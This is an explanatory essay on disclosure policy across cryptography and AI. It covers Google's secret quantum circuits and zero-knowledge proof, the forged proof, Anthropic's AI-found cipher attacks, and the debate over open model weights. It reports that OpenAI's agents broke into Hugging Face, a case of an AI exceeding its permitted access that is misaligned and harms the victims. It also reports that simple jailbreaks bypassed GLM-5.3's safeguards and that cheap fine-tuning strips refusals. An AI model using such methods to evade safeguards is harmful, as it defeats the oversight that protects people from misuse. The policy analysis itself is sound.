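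In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that papers and talks on cryptography might break arms export law. Hellman spoke at a conference that autumn anyway. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions, using the same patent powers as in the Second World War, and withdrew them within months, after protests. Bobby Inman, then director of the NSA, opened talks with the universities. In 1981 a study group recommended voluntary review, in which authors could send their manuscripts to the NSA and were free to ignore its requests.

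Some researchers took part, but the arrangement had no legal force and faded as the field grew. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, but an activist obtained a copy and posted it on the internet. Cryptographers now normally publish attacks as well as designs, and they trust a method only after many outsiders have failed to break it.

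### What Google found and withheld

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, studied a kind of public-key cryptography that protects web traffic, software updates and most cryptocurrencies. Each user has a private key, which is a secret number. The user's computer takes a fixed point on a curve and "adds" it to itself that many times, using a special rule, to produce a public key that anyone may see. This calculation is easy, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the private key from the public one in a reasonable time.

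A large quantum computer could break some widely used cryptography with an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built a large enough machine. The size needed depends partly on the circuit, the list of elementary operations the machine must carry out. Researchers describe the resources a circuit needs mainly by its number of logical qubits and its number of Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of quantum memory, each made from hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive operations that largely determine the running time.

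The team came from Google, two Californian universities and the Ethereum Foundation. They reported two circuits for breaking the 256-bit curve that the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 and 70 million. They estimated that either could run within minutes on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. Earlier estimates were nearly 20 times higher. The best earlier design for speed needed about 200 million Toffoli gates and roughly twice as many logical qubits.

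The full calculation would take 18 to 23 minutes, but an attacker could do half of it before seeing the victim's public key. The attacker could then find the private key about nine minutes after the victim announces a Bitcoin payment. The Bitcoin network takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, and the team estimated the chance of stealing the money before then at slightly under 41%.

Google's researchers had previously published their code-breaking circuits in full. This time they withheld the detailed designs, arguing that these could help criminals or hostile states. They compared this decision to coordinated disclosure of a flaw that will take a long time to fix. The fix is post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Adopting it is slow, and for some bitcoin owners it is impossible. About 1.7 million bitcoin are held in an early type of address that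 displays the public key, and owners who have lost the private keys to these addresses cannot move their coins somewhere safer.

The team still wanted to publish an estimate of the computing resources the attack would need, because defenders who think an attack is further away than it is may put off preparing. They also worried that an unsupported figure could do damage, since a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. A proof would let sceptics check the figure. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to follow its example.

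Craig Gidney, who designed the improved circuits, describes a less settled decision. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he writes that he found the improvement about a year earlier and meant to publish it, as he had with similar work, but for the first time people objected. Publishing a proof instead of the circuits was a compromise, which he readily accepted because he had always wanted to publish such a proof.

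### How the proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about why. Google's proof concerns a circuit that adds two points on the curve, which is the most expensive part of the attack. The team produced it in five steps:

1. They wrote a public checking program that takes a circuit, simulates it on an ordinary computer, and counts its qubits and gates. Ordinary computers cannot simulate most large quantum circuits, but they can simulate the restricted kind that Google used here.
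2. The program calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of the secret circuit. Publishing the hash stops the team from substituting a different circuit later.
3. The program uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs, so the team cannot pick easy ones.
4. It runs the circuit on every input. If any answer is wrong, or the circuit exceeds the stated limits, the program stops.
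5. Special software runs the checking program and produces a short proof that it reached the end. Anyone can verify this proof without seeing the circuit.

If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99^9,024, or about 1 in 2^130. A cheat could get new test inputs by making trivial changes to the circuit, but would need far too many attempts for this to be practical. Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions are wrong, so the circuit doesn't have to be perfect.

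The proof covers one addition, and the full attack needs 28. Each addition also requires looking up values in a table, which uses another 3 × 2^16 (196,608) Toffoli gates. For the circuit with fewer qubits, the total is therefore 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates. The full attack also needs 16 more qubits.

| | Circuit with fewer qubits | Circuit with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
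| Logical qubits for one addition (proved limit) | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Toffoli gates for one addition (proved limit) | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Logical qubits for the full attack (calculated) | 1,191 | 1,441 |
| Toffoli gates for the full attack (calculated) | 81 million | 64 million |
| Limits announced for the full attack | 1,200 qubits, 90 million gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million gates |

Experts can check the step from one addition to 28 because earlier published papers used the same method. Writers have sometimes confused the figures for one addition with those for all 28. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) gives roughly the computation needed for one addition as the amount needed to break a key, which makes the attack look as if it needs about 30 times less computation than it does.

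The proof does not cover the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits or the running time. Those depend on assumptions about future hardware, such as an error rate of one in a thousand operations and a control system that reacts within ten microseconds. The proof also does not show when anyone will build such a machine, or whether there is a circuit that needs fewer resources.

The team acknowledged that their statement reveals the general type of circuit and a standard technique for combining additions, but said that all recent work had used both. They also noted the irony that a quantum computer of the kind they warn about could forge such a proof, because the proof relies on elliptic curves.

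### The forged proof

In April 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, along with a forged proof that Google's own software accepted as genuine. The proof stated that the company had a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The forgery took about two weeks and did not require a quantum computer.

Keegan Ryan, the researcher behind the forgery, had found mistakes in Google's checking program rather than made a quantum breakthrough. One let a circuit use Toffoli gates that the program didn't count. Another let it erase a qubit in a way no real quantum circuit could. His circuit actually used nearly six million Toffoli gates and would not have worked on a quantum computer.

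Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version on 15 April, with new proofs for the same secret circuits. The forgery had shown that a dishonest team could pass the original test, so people who doubted Google's honesty could not rely on that test. The forgery gave no evidence that Google's team had cheated, and the original claim was better supported once Google had closed the loopholes and its circuits had passed again.

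Trail of Bits concluded that a zero-knowledge proof does not remove the need for trust. Readers no longer have to trust the scientists, but they have to trust the programming language, the proof software and the people who wrote the checking program. Another expert can examine a published circuit if it looks suspicious, but nobody outside the team could examine Google's circuits, so any mistake in the checking program mattered much more. To convince outsiders while keeping the circuits secret, Google had to be unusually open about everything else. Ryan could find the mistakes only because Google had published the checking program with thorough instructions.

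### The reproduction

At the start of June, about two months after Google's announcement, a researcher at the French institute Inria published working circuits of almost the same size. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher released his code, and tests on random inputs suggested that his circuits fail about as rarely as Google's. He did not discuss Google's arguments for secrecy in detail, but said he was following the earlier practice of making such results fully reproducible.

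Gidney congratulated him and explained how he had done it. The most computationally demanding part of adding points is a multiplication. A few months before publishing the proof, Google's researchers had described a more efficient multiplication method in a paper on an unrelated quantum algorithm. The team knew that anyone who read both papers could combine them, and Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year.

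*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, tried to improve the same kind of circuit. Each entrant could build on everyone else's verified entries. By 26 July they had cut the contest's score, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, to half of Google's figure. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the contest's task was slightly easier than the one in a real attack. The organisers therefore adapted the winning circuit for a real attack. Their follow-up paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), describes another circuit, with no errors detected in 100,000 tests.

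| Circuits for one addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2026 (secret) | 1,175 or 1,425 | 2.7 or 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, June 2026 (public) | 1,192 or 1,446 | 2.4 or 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, September 2026 (public) | 1,162 or 1,419 | 1.7 or 1.4 million |

The teams count some resources differently, so small gaps in the table mean little, but the trend is clear. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (November 2026) cites a public design for the full attack that needs 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits and 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates, well under half of Google's 70 million.

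### What two months of secrecy achieved

The delay almost certainly prevented no attacks, because nobody had a quantum computer that could run the circuits. To protect anyone, the secret would have had to last until such a machine existed. Gidney put the chance of one within years at between 10% and 50%. From the start, other researchers were very likely to find the circuits before then, even if they were never published.

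Gidney also thinks announcing a secret makes it harder to keep. Quantum computing is a small field, and refusing to share a solution can attract many more people to the problem. He says Google's paper led directly to a public challenge to improve the circuits. Telling rivals that a solution exists also saves them from wondering whether they are wasting their time, just as physicists learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. And criminals and spies learn from a proof exactly whom to threaten or bribe. He concluded that "we should just publish openly."

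It is less clear that secrecy made more efficient attacks arrive sooner. Trail of Bits pointed out that a detailed paper is easier to improve on than a vague one, so full publication in March might have led to the same designs even faster. Gidney's criticism also leaves out a benefit of the proof, which let his colleagues release the resource estimate without settling their disagreement about whether to publish. Defenders gained from this compromise if Google would otherwise have stayed silent for another year. But if Google would otherwise have published in full, defenders gained nothing from the secrecy and had to wait two months for circuits they could inspect.

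A zero-knowledge proof would be more useful for a result that outsiders are unlikely to rediscover before defenders can act. The result would also need to be a claim that a computer program can check. That rules out most dangerous findings in biology, since no program can confirm that a virus spreads between ferrets. Trail of Bits argues that even then, the proof is no substitute for eventually publishing the details, which defenders use to build and test their protection.

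### An attack published before anyone was at risk

Anthropic made the opposite choice in July, when it published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer confirm who sent a message or a software update. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find signatures that resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

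According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Its supervising researcher did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. The model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, which halved the scheme's effective key size. For the smallest version, recovering a key took 2^38 steps instead of 2^64, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, but doubling key sizes to restore the intended security would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

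Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. On 28 July it published the full method, including code that demonstrates the attack, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The newsletter qtonicquantum reported that the withdrawal came 17 hours after publication, but noted that the designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, Wetmore (2026) considered the withdrawal a sign that NIST's process had worked. He works for Entrust, a security company, but his point is sound, because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. Publishing the method therefore gave attackers nothing to attack and kept a weak design from becoming a standard.

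Anthropic had another reason to invite outside scrutiny. On the same day, it published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Mythos Preview found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If AI produces such results faster than a company's own staff can check them, keeping them private also leaves mistakes uncorrected.

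Anthropic said the harder decision would come when a model finds a weakness in encryption that people already rely on. It asked academics, governments and industry to help decide what researchers should do in that case.

### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published results closer to that situation. They concern lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems are easy to solve with a secret key and extremely hard without one. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make encryption more efficient but may help an attacker.

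Anthropic's model found a new quantum attack on some structured lattice problems. Two weeks before publication, the company shared the work with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. The panel released its own verdict on the same day as the papers.

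CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that if designers enlarged lattices by making each structured component larger, the attack's work would increase much more slowly than experts had believed. But the standards keep each component the same size and gain strength by adding more of them. At the sizes in use, the new attack is far less efficient than older ones. Even against the smallest versions, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is many more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

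The panel advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods, because the older systems take far fewer quantum resources to break. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards in practice. The other papers were more reassuring because they strengthened the case for cryptography that uses unstructured lattices.

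Other experts broadly agreed. Ryan (2026), the researcher who forged Google's proof, concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that the research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography and advised organisations to keep to the centre's existing timetable for switching to it.

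These experts could give a clear answer within days because they could read the argument. The lattice proofs are also machine-checked, but for a different purpose from Google's. Readers can confirm that the mathematics is right and see which feature of the lattices makes the attack possible. Designers need to know this to decide which alternatives are safer. Publication also helps anyone who wants to strengthen the attack, but organisations are still choosing their post-quantum systems, and changing those choices later will cost more.

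CIRG also asked AI companies to share their failed attacks, including which systems resisted and how much effort the companies had spent. Such reports would help users and offer little to an attacker. If a company publishes only its successful attacks, people can't tell a strong system from one that nobody has tested.

### A warning that outsiders cannot check

Two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA and two other American agencies issued a joint statement, reported in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). It said that AI companies had privately reported new findings that weaken some of the encryption people already rely on, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told those who run and supply the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

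The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice research. He would not name the affected algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NCSC had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made it and why it was secret.

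The official advice was confusing. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, reported that the NSA disagreed with the rest of the government about how urgent the danger was. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the NSA also signed the calmer statement. A weakness that poses no immediate threat to most people can still justify hurrying to protect military secrets. The NCSC called for "urgent action" in the title of its response but pointed organisations to the timelines it had already set.

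One reason to take the warning seriously is that officials in two countries have vouched for the discovery. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) also reports that companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI had joined the NSA's call for a faster transition. But the British confirmation began with American information, and officials were already urging organisations to make the same change. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so outsiders cannot assume that it will reveal everything that would help them.

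Users do not need to settle these doubts before acting. Several precautions make sense whichever algorithm is affected:

- finding out where they use encryption and which methods they rely on, then removing those that officials no longer approve
- starting with information that must stay secret for many years, because an adversary can record it now and decrypt it later
- combining two methods with different mathematical foundations, so that breaking one is not enough
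- choosing the strongest settings that each system can support
- building systems in which they can replace one method without redesigning the rest

CIRG had recommended the last three after the lattice papers, and the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) gives similar advice about making encryption easy to replace. These steps cost money, but organisations would have to take most of them anyway to prepare for quantum computers.

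Users still cannot tell what to replace first, so a small company with one engineer may spend a year replacing the wrong component. Post-quantum public-key methods will help if the weakness lies in the older public-key methods they replace, but much less if it lies in a cipher such as AES, which organisations will keep using alongside them. The official advice suggests that the weakness is in the older public-key methods, but nobody has confirmed this.

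A zero-knowledge proof would not solve this problem. It could convince people that the discovery is real, but Whitehouse has already said so, and users would still not know which algorithm is affected. Naming the algorithm would help them set priorities but also tell attackers where to look. Officials could instead show the details in confidence to an independent panel, as Anthropic did with the lattice papers, and let the panel publish advice on which kinds of system need attention first. Officials would have to trust the panel not to leak the discovery, but users would no longer depend entirely on the judgment of an agency that may want to exploit it.

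## Releasing or withholding the weights of AI models

Outsiders rebuilt Google's secret code-breaking circuits in about two months. AI companies that withhold a trained model can also expect others to catch up, though copying a large model costs more than copying a circuit. OpenAI made the first widely discussed attempt to gain time this way with GPT-2 in 2019.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news stories. It released bigger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing an older name for the coordinated disclosure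 of software flaws.

OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a similar model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that researchers needed the tools to guard against them. The team behind Grover, the fake-news generator, argued that criminals could easily build their own and that hiding a weakness does not make anyone secure. Yet for several months they gave the weights of the larger Grover models only to researchers who emailed them. Others doubted OpenAI's motives. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) reports that the researcher Zachary Lipton suggested withholding the model was either futile or a way to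 create hype.

In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the largest GPT-2 to show that OpenAI's delay in releasing the model was futile. They argued that an attacker could have made a copy too. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was taking several. But a software maker can use that month to write a patch. No patch could stop people from believing a well-written lie, so OpenAI's delay could only give researchers time to study misuse and build detectors.

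In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners had shown that people could retrain GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. Its detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone. Some misuse could have gone unnoticed, since it's hard to tell from a fake review what wrote it. But by then the students' copy had been public for more than two months without any obvious wave of machine-written propaganda. OpenAI had probably overestimated the danger of this model. The precaution also did little to hold up other researchers, who waited nine months at most.

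### What changes when anyone can download a model

People use a closed model by sending requests to its owner's computers. The owner can screen those requests, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Someone who downloads open weights runs the model on their own machine, where the developer has no control over it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that such models come with "no undo button", since anyone can copy the files and pass them on indefinitely.

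Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this with further training, called fine-tuning, which takes far less computing power than building a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Licences are a weak substitute for these safeguards. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

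Open weights let scientists examine a model's internal calculations, alter parts of it and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same copy. The owner of a closed model can change or retire it in the middle of a study. However, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the full account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Without that account, researchers may not be able to find out where a model learned something.

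### The case for publishing weights

Some supporters of open weights are most concerned about who controls the technology. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Users of closed models can lose access to them overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026 when US export controls forced the company to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them.

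Krikorian also argues from competition. Mozilla began as a challenge to one company's control of access to the web, and he sees AI companies seeking similar control. Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wants American companies to release more open models. He has a commercial interest in this, since people who run their own models need chips.

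Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave privacy as one reason for releasing model weights in a 2024 essay, which *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends as one of the clearest on the subject. He argued that many organisations hold data too sensitive to send to another company's servers. A hospital can instead run an open model in its own building. Farmers in East Africa already use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants where there is no signal.

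Open models can also help defenders when safeguards prevent them from using closed ones. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on leading American models stopped the platform's staff from using them to investigate. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A closed model's owner could fix this by loosening restrictions for verified defenders, but a victim may not have time to apply.

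### The case for withholding them

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours more caution about open release. Researchers at his company argued for this in detail after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete software attacks without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never succeeded against Anthropic's protected models. They concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that defenders could use the model too.

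GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building working attacks, succeeding in 50 of 410 attempts compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from limits on free competitors, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.3 separately and also found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

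A model's skill in a test does not establish how much harm follows. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long defended open models, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month. He thought this weakened the case for a ban. Later that month there was a run of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took this as the moment when AI's risks to computer security began to materialise. But the flaws are poor evidence against open weights in particular, because people also use closed models to find flaws, as researchers did in PHP.

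Özcan and colleagues warn against waiting for proof of harm, because a developer who learns that a model is dangerous after publishing it can do nothing about the copies. This argument is persuasive for a model whose misuse could kill many people, but less so for one that makes existing kinds of crime somewhat easier, since defenders also lose something when a useful model stays closed.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

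The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to avoid choosing between releasing and withholding a model's weights by removing the dangerous skill and then publishing the model. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained version of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced it on 23 October 2026 as a service on the company's own computers, and the company released the weights on 4 November.

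During development, Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training text and security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model attempts problems and developers reward success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

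It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test relied on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the core of the Linux operating system, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
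| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the effect of removing data from the model's further training. With that data, the training would have raised the hacking score by 57.2 percentage points. Removing it reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model failed twice as often as a version trained with that data, but it still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

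Filtering therefore reduced the skill but did not come close to removing it, probably because exploiting a flaw depends heavily on understanding code, which Moonshot wanted the model to do well. Filtering may work better when a dangerous skill depends on a narrow body of specialised data, as it may in some biological models. People who download K3.1 Pro can also train it on security material themselves, since much of that material is public. Moonshot's comparison does not show how much effort it would take to recover the lost 9.5 points.

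Moonshot defended the release by saying that it did not want open weights to extend the absolute limit of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under this rule, each time a closed company releases a model that is better at hacking, the level of hacking ability that Moonshot may release also rises, even though only the closed company can screen requests.

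The DeepSeek result is a better defence, because attackers who wanted a free model could already download a slightly stronger one. But it also means that Moonshot's cuts protected few people. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what the whole field should do matters here, because if DeepSeek and Z.ai had filtered their data too, attackers would have had to use a weaker model or do the retraining themselves. Moonshot did give other developers a measurement to copy by publishing scores for the same model with and without a safety measure, which few companies do.

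### How far open models trail closed ones

Withholding a model's weights keeps its abilities from the public only until someone publishes an equally good model, which limits how much time defenders can gain.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far an open model trailed closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it had grown because no better open model had appeared since. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

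Mozilla compared how long a task each kind of model could complete. CAISI (2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June.

| Measured by | Ability | Open model's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
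| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the time available for defence has been shrinking. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI had put the general gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

These figures start from a closed model's public release. A company that gives a model to defenders before releasing it can gain extra time, because rivals have less chance to learn from it. The two House committees behind the November report accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own models on those answers. If that accounts for much of the Chinese developers' progress, keeping a model off the market also slows its imitators.

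Anthropic gained nearly five months between its announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Large companies with their own engineers could use that time to repair their products, but most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch in early November. For dangers that take years to defend against, such as a weakness in widely used encryption or a new pathogen, a few months would make little difference.

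### The House chairs' report

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so the argument over releasing weights is now about trade and security as well as misuse. On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of these models. In the headline of their *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), they accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

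American firms have reportedly adopted Chinese AI models because they are cheap, adaptable and good enough. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has used 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely the models are used.

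The chairs' concerns about misuse focus on hacking. They cite GLM-5.3's skill at hacking and how easily its safeguards can be removed. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence than a test score because someone used AI in a real crime. It is evidence against releasing weights only if the attacker ran a downloaded copy of the model, because DeepSeek could have cut off a customer of its online service.

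They devote more of their argument to national advantage. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American telephone companies bought that equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove it. They argue that Chinese developers sell below cost with state support, and that Beijing wants foreign firms to depend on its technology. They also point to newer licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate terms.

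A downloaded model creates less dependence than a telephone network. Its maker cannot switch it off, and a company can keep using the old version while it looks for a replacement. Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. DoorDash's estimate that replacement could take six months applied to one model built into a larger system. The chairs make a stronger argument when they warn that a Chinese model may behave differently in ways ordinary tests miss, because a company that relies on the model would also take on any hidden weakness.

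The two sets of concerns call for different remedies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to build competitive American open models. Those steps could reduce dependence on China, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3, and a powerful American open model would be just as hard to recall. Congress could therefore follow this advice and leave the risk of misuse unchanged or slightly higher. The chairs' separate proposals to share information about threats and strengthen defences would do more to counter hacking, whichever country a model comes from.

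### Between open and closed

Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the decision into what to release, when, and to whom. This allows many options between publishing everything and keeping a model on company servers, and developers have tried several.

| Option | Example | Who runs it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service first, weights later | Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks | The developer, with outside testers | Two weeks is too short for most repairs |
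| Removing risky training data | Kimi K3.1 Pro | The developer | Much of the skill may remain |
| Restrictive licence | Kimi K3 | The developer, through the courts | Criminals ignore it |
| Weights for approved researchers | Grover | The developer or a research institute | One recipient can leak them |
| Release according to tested risk | Proposed by Özcan and colleagues | Testing institutes and governments | There is no agreed standard |

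Z.ai spent its two weeks testing GLM-5.3 with vetted security firms, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai argued that defenders needed "an open shield", but acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, from the same newsletter, describes Moonshot's licence for K3 as restrictive. Such terms can bind a large company with lawyers and a reputation, so they protect a developer's income better than they prevent crime.

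Giving weights only to researchers has a poor record of preventing leaks. Meta did this with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. A company can instead let researchers inspect and alter a model on the company's computers without giving them a copy. This preserves much of the scientific benefit, but the company decides who gets access and can monitor what they do. An independent institute would be a better host for researchers who want to investigate the company itself.

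Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that they have reduced its risks enough. Developers would supply the evidence, safety institutes and other specialists would set the thresholds and test models against them, and governments would enforce the result. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought in 2019 that an established process with outside participants would stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep valuable research to themselves.

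Governments already have staff who can test a model before its weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 together in July 2026, when it was available online but Moonshot had not yet published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of attacks against the software inside Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives 76.2% as the average for leading American models. The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not block requests to develop attacks. Moonshot published the weights as planned, and neither institute had the authority to stop a Chinese company from doing so.

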